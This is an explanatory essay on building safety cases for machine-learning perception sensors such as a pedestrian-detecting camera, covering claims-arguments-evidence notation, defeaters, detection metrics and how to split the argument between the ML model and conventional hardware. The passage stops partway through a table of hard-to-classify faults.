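# Safety cases for machine-learning perception sensors: arguing the ML and the conventional parts separately

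## What a safety case for a perception sensor has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A perception sensor is a device that turns light, sound or radio echoes into a description of its surroundings, such as the position of a person on the road ahead. Many of these sensors now use machine learning (ML). Engineers train a model on example images to recognise a person, instead of writing out a rule. The safety case for such a sensor has to cover both the equipment, which must survive heat, vibration and electrical faults, and the model, which recognises patterns statistically and is sometimes wrong even when every part works.

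Hawkins (2025) traces safety cases to the aftermath of British industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*. Railways, aviation, medicine and defence have since adopted them. Automated driving is a recent addition. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety-case approach.

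Engineers use a safety case during development to find out what they have not yet shown. A regulator, or the "duty holder" who is responsible for the risk, reads it to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A carmaker that buys a sensor also needs the supplier's safety case, because the case for the whole vehicle will depend on it.

### A camera that reports pedestrians

A forward-facing camera, for example, might report pedestrians to a vehicle's braking controller. The lens focuses light onto the image chip, a grid of light-sensitive cells that converts it into numbers. Image processing then corrects exposure and lens distortion and scales the picture to a fixed size. The trained model, usually a deep neural network, takes one picture at a time and outputs boxes, each with a label ("pedestrian") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Post-processing, which is ordinary code, drops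 the boxes with low scores, compares successive pictures and confirms a pedestrian once enough of them show a match. The camera then sends the pedestrian's position to the braking controller.

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) analyses an aircraft system with almost the same chain, which uses a camera to detect No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis. Pai notes that the processing before the model is meant to keep images in service consistent with the training images, which also applies here. A change to the lens or the exposure software can therefore alter the model's output even if the model itself is unchanged.

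*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how safety engineers start from the requirements on the whole system, work out how each ML component could contribute to a hazard, and set requirements for that component accordingly. For the camera, the obvious hazard is that the vehicle hits someone, so the camera must report people early enough for the vehicle to brake. It must also avoid reporting people who aren't there, because braking hard with a lorry close behind could cause a crash. The controller must also be able to detect when the camera has stopped working.

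All these requirements apply within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the designers intend the system to operate. The camera's ODD might be city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and on lit roads at night, without snow. A safety case written for that ODD gives no assurance about how the camera performs in snow.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Adelard, a British safety consultancy, developed a notation called Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE) for setting out such a case. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is something factual, such as a test report or a design review. An argument is an explanation of why pieces of evidence or smaller claims are enough to establish a larger claim. The case forms a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

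The top claim for the camera might read "the camera is adequately safe as a pedestrian sensor for this vehicle within its ODD". Nobody can test that directly, so the writer has to work down to claims that somebody can test. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, studied the structure of real cases and derived a small set of standard steps for doing this. There are five:

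- Concretion gives a vague term a precise meaning. "Adequately safe" might become, among other things, "misses fewer than 2 in 10,000 pedestrians who step into the vehicle's path".
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, for instance performance by day and performance by night. A template that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote at Adelard uses this step to separate what the trained model delivers from everything else about the sensor.
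- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent. Tests on a pre-production camera can support a claim about the production camera if the two share a design.
- Calculation works out one value from others, such as the chance of missing a person altogether from the chance of missing them in a single picture.
- Evidence incorporation ties a claim to a particular document or result.

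Each step usually needs a side claim, which states the condition that makes the step valid. Dividing the camera's performance into day and night works only if day and night together cover the whole ODD. If dusk belongs to neither, both sub-claims could be true and the parent claim false. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want every step to be deductive where possible, so that the sub-claims and the side claim together guarantee the parent claim. Many existing cases use inductive steps, where the sub-claims only make the parent claim likely. Bloomfield and Rushby accept an inductive step where nothing better is available, provided the writer marks the gap.

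Evidence about an ML model shows why side claims deserve attention. Suppose a camera's model found 9,120 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a set of test images. The safety case needs a broader claim, such as "the model finds at least 90% of pedestrians in pictures taken within the ODD". Moving from the test result to that claim takes a substitution step, whose side claim is that the test images represent the ODD. Most of the difficulty is in justifying that side claim, since the arithmetic is easy.

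There is also the question of how much a piece of evidence is worth. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how probable the evidence E would be if the claim C were true, and how probable if it were false. One measure, which goes back to wartime codebreaking, is

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

A good camera would get through a sunny afternoon's drive without missing a pedestrian perhaps 99% of the time, and a mediocre one perhaps 95% of the time. The ratio is about 1.04 and its logarithm is close to zero, so such a drive provides very little evidence about which camera is on the car. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend putting numbers into the formula, and they find the informal question useful enough.

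The common alternative to CAE is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Hawkins calls the most widely used notation for safety arguments. GSN's goals correspond to CAE's claims, its strategies to arguments and its solutions to evidence, so a writer can put the same case in either notation. GSN also has separate boxes for context and assumptions.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim or the step that supports it. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a test log in which the camera repeatedly missed people in wheelchairs. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, which may still be true. For example, if the test pictures came from a camera with a different lens, the 91% result might hold for the production camera, but the test would not have shown that it does.

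*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats a claim or step as unsupported while a defeater against it remains open, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the tree. The engineers investigate the defeater and may refute it with an argument and evidence. If the defeater is correct, they have to change the camera or the case, unless the flaw is small enough to accept openly as a residual risk. In the dusk example, the remedy might be a third sub-claim with its own tests, or a narrower ODD. By the end of 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby had added a sixth block to the notation, the exact defeater, which states the negation of a claim so that the writer can argue for the claim by refuting its negation.

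Safety cases need this structure because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to conclude that it is. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had missed the key dangers and called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues more generally that they invite confirmation bias. Defeaters partly address this by recording doubts in the case so that a writer can't quietly drop them, but somebody still has to think of each doubt.

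### Three ways the camera can fail

A random hardware fault is a physical fault that occurs at an unpredictable time but at a rate engineers can estimate. For example, the manufacturer can't predict when a capacitor in a particular camera's power supply will wear out and make the picture go black, but it can estimate how many cameras will fail this way per million hours.

A systematic fault comes from the specification, design or manufacture, and recurs whenever the same conditions occur. Suppose the post-processing code discards any detection box that touches the edge of the picture. Every camera of that design will miss a pedestrian stepping in from the side until someone corrects the code.

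An output insufficiency is a wrong or inadequate output from a model that is running as built, with no fault in its hardware or code. For example, a camera might fail to report a woman crossing in front of a low sun. The low sun is the triggering condition, the external circumstance that brings out the insufficiency.

Engineers have long put numbers on hardware faults. For software they have mostly declined to. Pai explains that civil aviation sets quantitative failure targets for hardware, while software developers follow a process whose rigour rises with the severity of the possible harm. A trained model fits this arrangement badly. Once training has stopped, the model is deterministic: the same image always produces the same answer, right or wrong, which makes its errors look like systematic faults. But the images that reach it vary in ways nobody controls. Pai therefore defines a failure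 probability for the model by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong:

$$\Pr(f(x) \neq y) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here f(x) is the model's output for the image x, y is the correct output, Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs in use, and the indicator 1_f(x) equals 1 when the model's output is wrong and 0 otherwise.

Under this formula, the same model can have different failure probabilities in different places. Suppose a model's only weakness is that it misses everyone who stands against a low sun. If such a person appears in 1 picture out of 200 in one city and 1 out of 50 in another, the model's failure probability is 0.5% in the first city and 2% in the second. A failure rate means little without an account of how often each condition occurs, which is why Pai treats that account as a key part of defining the ODD.

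### Why nobody can verify the model line by line

With ordinary software, a reviewer can find and read the code that implements a requirement, then check that tests have exercised every branch. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, explain why this doesn't work for a neural network. There is generally no formal specification, because nobody can define in pixel values what counts as a pedestrian, including one carrying an umbrella or half hidden by a parked van. Engineers instead specify the required behaviour largely through labelled pictures. This specification leaves out cases the pictures don't cover, and the model may learn something other than what its designers meant.

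Reading the finished model does not help much either, because it consists of a very large number of numbers, and no particular group of them corresponds to "detect people with umbrellas". A reviewer can still check the program that carries out the arithmetic, but the model's answer can be wrong even if that program has no errors.

Testing cannot cover every possible input. Even a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take about 10^24,000 different forms. Mohseni and colleagues also cite a review of automotive software practice in which about 40% of the standard safety methods did not apply to ML models. Many others do, particularly for the code around the model. The evidence for the recognition task itself has to come mostly from the data, the training process and measured performance, whereas a laboratory can test the camera's resistance to heat or vibration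 by checking sample units against fixed limits.

### Counting detections

Measuring performance requires a rule for when a box is correct. The usual criterion is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the model's box shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. A common rule accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5. Bloomfield and colleagues point out in the Adelard template that this rule treats different mistakes unevenly. A box can be 41% too large in both directions and still score 0.5, while a box of the right size gets the same score when it is only about 18% out of place in each direction. For a vehicle that has to judge whether someone is on the kerb or in the road, the error in position may well be worse.

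Suppose a few test pictures contain five pedestrians, and the model produces six boxes. The table lists the boxes from highest to lowest confidence score.

| Box | Confidence | Correct? | Recall so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | yes | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.93 | yes | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.81 | no | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.74 | yes | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.62 | no | 0.60 | 0.60 |
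| 6 | 0.52 | yes | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the model detects. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. If the post-processing keeps all six boxes, the model detects four of the five people, so recall is 0.80. Four of the six boxes are correct, so precision is 0.67. If the engineers raise the confidence threshold to 0.7, only the first four boxes remain. Precision rises to 0.75 and recall falls to 0.60, because there is one fewer phantom and one more missed person.

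Average precision condenses this trade-off into one number. It takes the best precision the model can achieve at or above each level of recall, and averages these values over all levels from 0 to 1. Here the five steps of 0.2 contribute precisions of 1, 1, 0.75, 0.67 and 0 (the model never finds the fifth pedestrian), which gives about 0.68. The result depends on the IoU threshold. If box 6 has an IoU of 0.6, it would count as wrong at a threshold of 0.7, and average precision would drop to 0.55. Mean average precision, as researchers report it for COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, averages the figure over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and over the object classes where there are several.

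Mean average precision is useful for comparing models but much less useful in a safety case. The camera on the road runs at one confidence threshold, so the safety case depends on recall and precision at that threshold, as Bloomfield and colleagues note.

Even at the right threshold, recall is measured per frame, meaning per single image, but a safety case is about performance per demand. A demand is an occasion on which the sensor must perform, such as one encounter with a pedestrian. An encounter may last for dozens of frames, and missing a few of them can be harmless.

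Pai's aircraft example shows how far apart the two numbers can be. The safety target allows fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 frames as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least 6. A miss therefore takes 7 or more failed frames. If the model misses 10% of frames, and misses them independently, the probability of missing the sign is

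$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, 0.1^{i}\; 0.9^{12-i} \approx 0.00005$$

or about 1 in 20,000. So a model with a recall of only 0.9 per frame can meet a target of 0.9998 per encounter.

That result depends heavily on errors in different frames being independent, which Pai assumes for the calculation. Successive pictures of a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark hedge look much alike, and a model that misses the pedestrian in one is likely to miss them in the next. In the extreme case, where the model detects the pedestrian in either all 12 frames or none, the probability of missing them is 10%, which is 500 times the target.

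## Dividing the sensor claim into an ML part and a conventional part

Bloomfield and colleagues at Adelard wrote a 135-page template for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It covers requirements, hazard analysis, sensors, monitors and later changes to the system. The division of the sensor claim takes only a couple of paragraphs and a diagram, but it determines which requirements the ML specialists have to argue and which they can leave to a test laboratory.

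### The template step by step

The top claim is "Sensor has property P", where P is a placeholder for whatever the vehicle needs from the sensor. For the pedestrian camera, P might be "adequately safe as a pedestrian sensor for this vehicle within its ODD". A safety analysis of the vehicle turns this into a list of requirements, which might include these five:

- The camera misses fewer than 2 in 10,000 pedestrians who step into the vehicle's path.
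- It places each pedestrian within 50 cm of their true position.
- It works between −40 and 85 °C.
- It keeps running through the dip in supply voltage when the engine starts.
- It warns the braking controller within 100 milliseconds if the picture fails.

Replacing P with the list of requirements is a substitution step, and its side claim is that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. The list is complete if it addresses every applicable safety issue, and valid if the behaviour it specifies would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A list can be valid for the issues it covers and still omit others.

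The writer then identifies the functions and performance that the trained model delivers, here the two requirements about pedestrians. Requirements on temperature, humidity, electrical supply and behaviour when hardware fails go in the conventional part. Bloomfield and colleagues expect type tests or bench tests to cover these. In a type test, engineers test a few sample units and take the results as evidence about all units of the same design. In a bench test, an engineer might cut the supply voltage in the laboratory and watch what the camera does.

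The remaining claim, that the ML component meets its object-recognition requirements, rests on two kinds of support. One comes from development: the algorithm suits the task, the data are adequate, the training process was sound, and the ML platform and tools are trustworthy. The other comes from simulated and real trials.

Development and trials both provide evidence about the same requirements, so strong evidence from one can make up for thinner evidence from the other. Development gives the engineers a prior belief about how well the camera recognises people, and trials then confirm or revise it. The ML and conventional parts, however, cover different requirements, so heat testing cannot make up for a model that misses pedestrians. Bloomfield and colleagues call the side claim about combining development and trials "extremely important and technically challenging".

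### What the template leaves undeveloped

Bloomfield and colleagues barely develop the conventional branch because, they argue, traditional engineering can already deal with a sensor's non-ML aspects. In their template for requirements, they also expect no new difficulties with the requirements on ordinary hardware and software.

This looks a bit optimistic given their next point, that conventional components may have to compensate for weaknesses in the ML components and so may face more complex requirements than usual. Suppose the model recognises people poorly in dim light and the engineers add an infrared lamp. The lamp's brightness, and what happens when it burns out, are now conventional safety requirements. No standard list of camera tests would have included them, and nobody could have specified them before measuring how well the model performs in dim light.

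The template also gives no separate argument for the ML platform and tools, which are the software libraries and other machinery that engineers use to build and run the model. It lists them as a significant open issue and leaves them for a separate sub-case. Bloomfield and colleagues think largely traditional methods would be enough for that sub-case, such as static analysis, which examines program code without running it. Most of the platform's evidence would therefore be conventional, even though the platform sits under the ML branch of the tree.

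The explanation of the sensor template does not state a side claim for the division itself, so users have to write and justify it themselves.

### The division as an argument

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The requirements on the camera capture the property P.
2. Every requirement falls in one part, ML or conventional.
3. Engineers have shown that each part meets its share of the requirements.
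4. If both parts meet their shares, the camera as a whole meets the requirements.

It follows that the camera has property P.

Premise 4 looks redundant. If a list has ten items, and four of them hold and the other six hold, then all ten hold. The trouble is that neither branch establishes its items unconditionally. The ML team tests the model on pictures from a camera in good working order, and its results apply to pictures like those. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the safety requirement on an ML system as a contract:

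$$\forall i \in I.\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M_S(i))$$

For every input i that satisfies the assumptions A, the output M_S(i) must satisfy the guarantees G. For the camera, A might include "the picture is sharp and the exposure is correct", and G might be "any pedestrian within 50 metres has a box around them". (In practice nobody can prove this for every input, so Burton settles for a high enough probability that G holds when A does.)

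The ML branch therefore shows only that G holds if A does. To conclude that the camera finds pedestrians, somebody has to establish A, and Burton leaves that to a separate argument. In the divided case it has to come from the conventional branch and from the limits of the ODD. If C stands for what the conventional branch establishes and D for the limits of the ODD, the case needs

$$C \wedge D \Rightarrow A$$

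The side claim for the division could then read: "Every requirement belongs to at least one part, and each part assumes only what the other part or the ODD guarantees." The interface contract is the written list of these assumptions and guarantees.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that in some early assurance cases, a split of this kind only showed the reader that the case for the parent claim continued in several sub-cases, much like a table of contents. A camera safety case can likewise have an ML chapter and a hardware chapter without any argument that the two together are enough to establish the parent claim.

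### Testing the premises

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) examine this template among others and object to the premise that the requirements capture the property. One of the template's sample claims about a whole vehicle is that it averages at most 89 crashes per million miles. A sample claim about a component is that YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't explain how the detection rate affects the crash rate, so a supplier could meet every requirement on its list without knowing whether the vehicle is safe.

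The best reply is that engineers can build the missing argument using a method from Salay and colleagues. The method starts with a limit on the probability that a perception error leads to a crash and divides it among "hazardous misperception patterns", each pairing a driving scenario with a sequence of errors that would cause a crash there. For the camera, one pattern might be failing to see a person within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames while that person crosses the road. The limit for each pattern is then broken down into how often the scenario occurs, how often the camera makes those errors, and how often a crash follows. Further steps lead to error rates per frame, which engineers can measure. This is a lot of work, but an undivided safety case would need it too, so the objection is to the requirements rather than to dividing the claim.

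Some requirements belong to both parts. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the ML component of SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian-braking system that runs in a simulator. One requirement is that the component can process at least 10 images a second. The speed depends on both the size of the model and the processor, so in a real camera this requirement belongs to both parts. The requirement to miss fewer than 2 in 10,000 pedestrians also belongs to both, because a miss can come from a black image as well as from a bad model.

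Usually the writer can split such a requirement until each piece belongs to one part. If the model needs 20 billion operations per picture, the ML part can guarantee that it never needs more, and the conventional part can guarantee that the processor performs 200 billion operations a second on that model, even at the highest permitted temperature. The allowance of 2 misses in 10,000 can also be divided, with perhaps 1.9 for the model and 0.1 for the hardware. A requirement that can't be split this way can go in both parts. The argument remains valid because each requirement only has to be in at least one part. Duplicating a requirement takes some extra work, but if one is left out, neither team may notice.

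The premise that engineers have shown each part to meet its share of the sensor claim means something different for the ML part than for the conventional part. A camera either passes its voltage test or fails it, but nobody can show that a model will recognise every pedestrian. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to demonstrate an ML requirement with complete certainty, and they recommend defining a threshold of acceptability as clearly as possible and justifying any shortfall. The SMIRK requirements set such thresholds: 93% accuracy within 80 metres, at most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres, and, in 99% of five-picture sequences, no pedestrian missed in more than one picture.

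Thresholds make the premise testable, but they don't solve the problem unless they come from an appropriate source. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from a worked example in the guidance they followed, then validated it empirically for their own system. That seems fine for a demonstrator that they say must never run in a real vehicle. For a product, the number would have to be derived from the vehicle's own crash target. Otherwise, the ML team could meet its share of the requirements without the camera having property P.

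The most serious doubts are about whether meeting both shares is enough. Suppose the camera passes a heat test at 85 °C, which checks that it draws the right current and still sends 30 pictures a second, and the model does well on its test pictures, all taken on drives in mild spring weather. Both teams have finished, but nobody has shown that the camera can detect a pedestrian after the car has stood in the sun all afternoon, when heat makes the image chip produce more noise.

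An interface contract would deal with this case. The ML team would state how much noise the model tolerates, and the heat test would measure noise as well as current. In a worked example for road signs, Hawkins (2025, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*) describes a processing step before the model that can reject pictures that are too dark or noisy, or that show signs of a damaged sensor. This step helps to enforce such a contract and lets the model's developers assume certain things about the pictures the model receives.

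But a contract can only list properties that somebody has thought of. A neural network may depend on features of the picture that its developers don't know about, such as the faint patterns that image compression leaves behind. I expect most disagreement about dividing the case to be about this problem.

The two teams can work separately and rely on the contract if a short list of measurable properties is enough to determine whether the model will work. Otherwise, they also have to test the complete production camera while it is hot, vibrating or several years old. Simulated trials can't replace these tests because, as Bloomfield and colleagues note, simulations may omit bumpy surfaces, temperature changes and the effects of water on the equipment.

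### Reasons for dividing, and what it costs

The main reason to divide the claim is that evidence that works well for one part can be nearly useless for the other. Engineers learn more from testing ten sample cameras in a heat chamber than from testing one, because the seals and solder joints differ slightly. Testing ten copies of the same model adds nothing, since they give identical answers to identical pictures, so the ML team needs pictures of thousands of different pedestrians instead. A single test plan for the whole camera would tend to test one part the wrong way.

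Dividing the claim also lets specialists work at the same time and limits what they have to redo. A supplier may retrain the model several times while the housing and the power supply stay the same. In principle, only the ML branch needs new evidence, but this again depends on the contract. A larger model, for example, makes the processor run hotter, so the old heat test no longer applies.

A third reason to divide the claim is that doubts about the model stay visible. A single checklist might show that the camera meets 212 of its 215 requirements, when the three failures all concern recognising people. In a divided case, those failures would leave the ML branch unfinished. Bloomfield and colleagues list some defeaters for this branch that they cannot yet answer. For example, the only remedy they give for the difficulty of comparing and combining ML performance metrics is further research.

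The same arrangement can give false comfort. The conventional branch may hold forty laboratory reports with clear passes, and a reader who leafs through them may come away thinking that the camera as a whole is well supported. According to *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, a 2024 paper on assurance by contracts, confidence in a conclusion depends on the justification for the inference and on every one of the premises. Suppose reviewers are 99.9% confident in the conventional branch and 80% confident in the ML branch. The average is about 90%, but the camera needs both branches to be right, so confidence in it can't exceed 80%. If the reviewers are also only 90% confident in the side claim that joins the branches, the guaranteed minimum falls to

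$$0.999 + 0.8 + 0.9 - 2 = 0.699$$

or about 70%. More laboratory reports would hardly change that figure.

The other main drawback of dividing the claim is that it can leave gaps between the ML and conventional parts. Even a sensible requirement can easily create one, as in SMIRK, where the ML component has to identify pedestrians when the radar reports an object less than 4 seconds from collision. If the radar misses a pedestrian, the vehicle may still hit them even though the ML component has violated no requirement. The ML argument therefore depends on an assumption about the radar's detection rate, which somebody outside the ML team has to support.

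On balance, dividing the sensor claim seems worthwhile, provided that one named person or team owns the side claim. Otherwise, each team can reasonably believe that the other is responsible for the heat-and-noise problem.

### Other ways to divide the case

The Adelard template divides mainly by function, starting from what the sensor has to do. Borg and colleagues divide by component, separating the pedestrian recognition component from the rest of the system. This component contains the detector and a check that rejects unfamiliar input, but not the radar, the brakes or the calculation of time to collision. An older paper, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), recommended that this standard, which covers functional safety in road vehicles, allow ML only at the component level, because wider use would rule out most system safety techniques.

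This division is easy to manage because a component has a clear boundary, a version number and usually an owner, but it fits less well with what a buyer cares about. The pedestrian camera confirms a person only after post-processing has compared several frames, so the recognition result the vehicle receives depends partly on conventional code outside the ML component. Even a perfect argument about the model would not show that the camera meets the 2 in 10,000 requirement.

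Putzer and Wozniak, researchers at fortiss, a Bavarian institute for software-intensive systems, divide by type of technology. Their October 2020 white paper, *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, treats AI as a third type beside hardware and software, because nobody can trace a requirement to a particular piece of a neural network as a reviewer can with ordinary code. Each AI element enters development with a required performance level and comes out with an indicator of how far engineers can trust it, which the rest of the system can use.

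*A Safety Case Pattern for Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Wozniak, Cârlan and colleagues, 2020) presents a related pattern and applies it to a pedestrian avoidance system. The pattern is part of a wider approach to safety cases for whole automotive systems. Salay and colleagues summarise it as an argument that the component's safety requirements are properly refined, the data are appropriate, the design is adequate and the training was sound. This is close to the development half of Adelard's ML branch, but Adelard's template gives trials a much larger role.

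Putzer and Wozniak also give a reason not to rely too heavily on any division. They regard trustworthiness, which for them includes safety, as an emergent property that arises from all the engineering work together and can't be implemented directly in one element. The safety case can still be argued in parts, and they themselves develop hardware, software and AI separately. But verification of the assembled system has to provide evidence that the separate arguments don't.

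Burton and Hawkins divide the sensor claim by the cause of failure. If the camera misses a pedestrian in a wheelchair because its training data contained too few people in wheelchairs, the miss falls under the ML argument. A processor fault that causes the same miss falls under functional safety, which standards such as ISO 26262 cover. Hawkins's example covers only errors caused by insufficiencies of the ML component, and assumes that random hardware failures and systematic faults in the execution platform are handled elsewhere.

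This division matches the evidence best, because engineers can estimate a failure rate for a processor but cannot do so in the same way for gaps in the training data. Its weakness is that a miss does not by itself show which part caused it. Bloomfield and colleagues encounter this problem in public reports of test drivers taking over from automated vehicles in California. A wrong route could come from the planning software or from bad sensor data, and readers cannot tell which from the reports. The manufacturer could often tell from its own logs, but only if the vehicle recorded enough data.

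Writers can also combine the divisions. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) starts from the claim that object detection is safe enough, argues over its safety-related properties, and then divides detection into sub-functions. All of this falls within what Adelard would call the ML branch. A camera supplier might divide the requirements by function at the top of the tree and by cause of failure further down, where the argument presents its evidence.

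The Adelard template mixes three criteria for dividing the claim, which are function, component and cause. It selects the functions that ML delivers, makes a claim about the ML component, and sets aside behaviour caused by hardware failure. The three criteria usually agree, but they give different answers when, for example, a scratched lens makes the model miss people. The function is then recognition, which ML delivers, but the faulty component is the lens and the cause is physical damage.

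## Deciding which part a requirement or fault belongs to

Rain is more common than a scratched lens and just as hard to assign to the ML or the conventional part. The camera must keep working in rain, which is a conventional requirement, and it must still recognise people in rain, which is an ML requirement. An engineer could call either one an "environmental requirement".

Bloomfield and colleagues use "environmental" in both senses. In their sensor template, environmental requirements belong to the conventional part. In their template for monitors, an "environmental guard" checks whether the surroundings differ from those the model was trained for, for instance whether the light is too poor to fly a drone.

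Written out separately, the two rain requirements might be:

- After an hour of heavy rain, the camera still sends clear pictures on time. A laboratory can spray a few sample cameras with water, look for leaks and check the pictures.
- In rain, the camera misses fewer than 2 in 10,000 pedestrians who step into the vehicle's path. The ML team needs pictures of many different people in rain, including people with umbrellas and people on dark, reflective roads.

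The spray test gives the same result if the camera is pointing at a blank wall, and the ML team can run many of its tests on recorded images without spraying a camera. If the writer classifies "works in rain" only as a type-test requirement, the camera can pass while the safety case contains no evidence about detecting people with umbrellas.

Snow is outside this camera's ODD, so the model doesn't have to recognise people in it. The housing still has to survive snow, because people park their cars outside. Something also has to detect the snow and stop the vehicle from relying on the camera. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues more generally that an autonomous system must be safe within its defined conditions, and that somebody or something must also keep it from operating outside them.

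### Sorting faults by their cause

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, classify the faults of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). They use the word "fault" broadly, so that it includes bad weather. There are five categories:

- Hardware faults are physical damage, ageing or electrical malfunctions, such as a broken lens or dead pixels.
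- Environmental faults come from outside the sensor, such as glare, fog or mud on the lens.
- Calibration faults are errors in the settings that relate the picture to the world, such as the camera's angle on the vehicle.
- Software faults are errors in the sensor's built-in code, such as incomplete noise reduction or lost frames.
- Synergistic faults are combinations of faults from different sources that interact.

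Possenti and colleagues assign each fault to the category of its root cause. One phenomenon can appear in two categories if it acts in two ways. Heat, for example, causes a hardware fault when it deforms the sensor's structure and a calibration fault when it makes the calibration drift over time.

Engineers usually can't find the root cause of a camera problem from the picture alone. A blurred picture could come from a broken vibration-reduction mechanism (hardware), condensation (environmental) or a drift in focal length (calibration). Dark dots could be dead pixels or dust on the image chip. Causes are also hard to separate in records from the road. According to *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an earlier analysis of why automated vehicles crashed or handed control back to a driver did not clearly separate faults from insufficiencies.

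Possenti and colleagues also relate their categories to two road-vehicle standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards from systems that work as built but aren't good enough for the situation. Hardware, calibration and software faults fall mainly under ISO 26262, environmental faults fall under ISO 21448, and synergistic faults lie where the two meet. The mapping is only indicative, and they say that miscalibration from ageing could fall under either standard. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a wider overlap, in which both standards deal with component insufficiencies, although ISO 26262 doesn't yet cover those of AI components well enough.

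The conventional and ML parts do not correspond exactly to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, respectively. The taxonomy's software category explicitly excludes errors in AI inference, so the taxonomy has no category for a model that misses a wheelchair user in a perfect picture.

The category can also depend on how far back an engineer traces the cause. Possenti and colleagues list water that gets into the housing and causes a short circuit as an environmental fault, but a worn seal that lets moisture into a lidar as a hardware fault. A camera that short-circuits in the rain has malfunctioned under either category, and the right evidence is a spray test. Sending all environmental faults to the ML team would make it responsible for leaking housings.

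### Faults that combine

One synergistic camera fault is a cracked lens that lets in moisture. The moisture condenses around the crack, and the crack and moisture together scatter light in complicated ways that change as the moisture changes.

Neither part of the safety case would necessarily cover a camera lens that is both cracked and misted. The hardware engineers might test a camera with a hairline crack in a dry laboratory and find the picture acceptable. The ML team might test the model on pictures taken through a misted but intact lens and find that it still recognises people. Both results could be correct, and the model could still miss people when the two faults occur together.

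Multiplying the probabilities of the two faults can badly underestimate how often they occur together. Suppose 1 camera in 1,000 has a cracked lens, and 1 in 100 has condensation on a given morning. If the faults were unrelated, 1 camera in 100,000 would have both. But if half of the cracked lenses let in enough moisture to mist up, 1 camera in 2,000 has both, which is 50 times as many.

Engineers can't test every combination of faults. Possenti and colleagues have released software that adds artificial faults to recorded sensor data. It has 41 routines for cameras, three of which combine faults. The other 38 could form 703 pairs, many of which would be harmless or impossible. It makes sense to start with pairs in which one fault makes the other more likely, as a crack makes moisture more likely. Possenti and colleagues derived their combinations from the single faults on their list, so the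 combinations are suggestions about what to test and don't show how often such failures happen in service.

For the cracked lens, the conventional part should include requirements to prevent and detect cracks. The ML part should cover recognition despite any damage that the camera may have but not report as a fault. Somebody also has to test a complete camera with both the crack and the moisture.

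### Eight hard cases

Many faults are easy to place. A German study, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), modelled a system's controllers and sensors to find ways it could become unsafe. Of the 103 causal scenarios it produced, 48 could be set aside at once as unrelated to SOTIF, in particular faults in control units and communication networks. The other 55 might involve a triggering condition and needed a closer look.

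The following table gives a reasonable allocation for eight cases that are harder to place.

| Case | Part | Reason | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead pixels | Conventional, and also ML if image processing doesn't fill the gaps | Cells in the image chip have failed | Failure rate and a limit on the number; recognition tests at that limit |
| Dirt on the lens | Both | The camera must clean the lens or report a blockage, and the model must cope with the remaining dirt | Cleaning and blockage tests; recognition tests through the permitted dirt |
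| Thermal noise | Both | All image chips get noisier as they heat up, even without a fault | Noise measurements in a heat chamber; recognition tests at the highest permitted noise |
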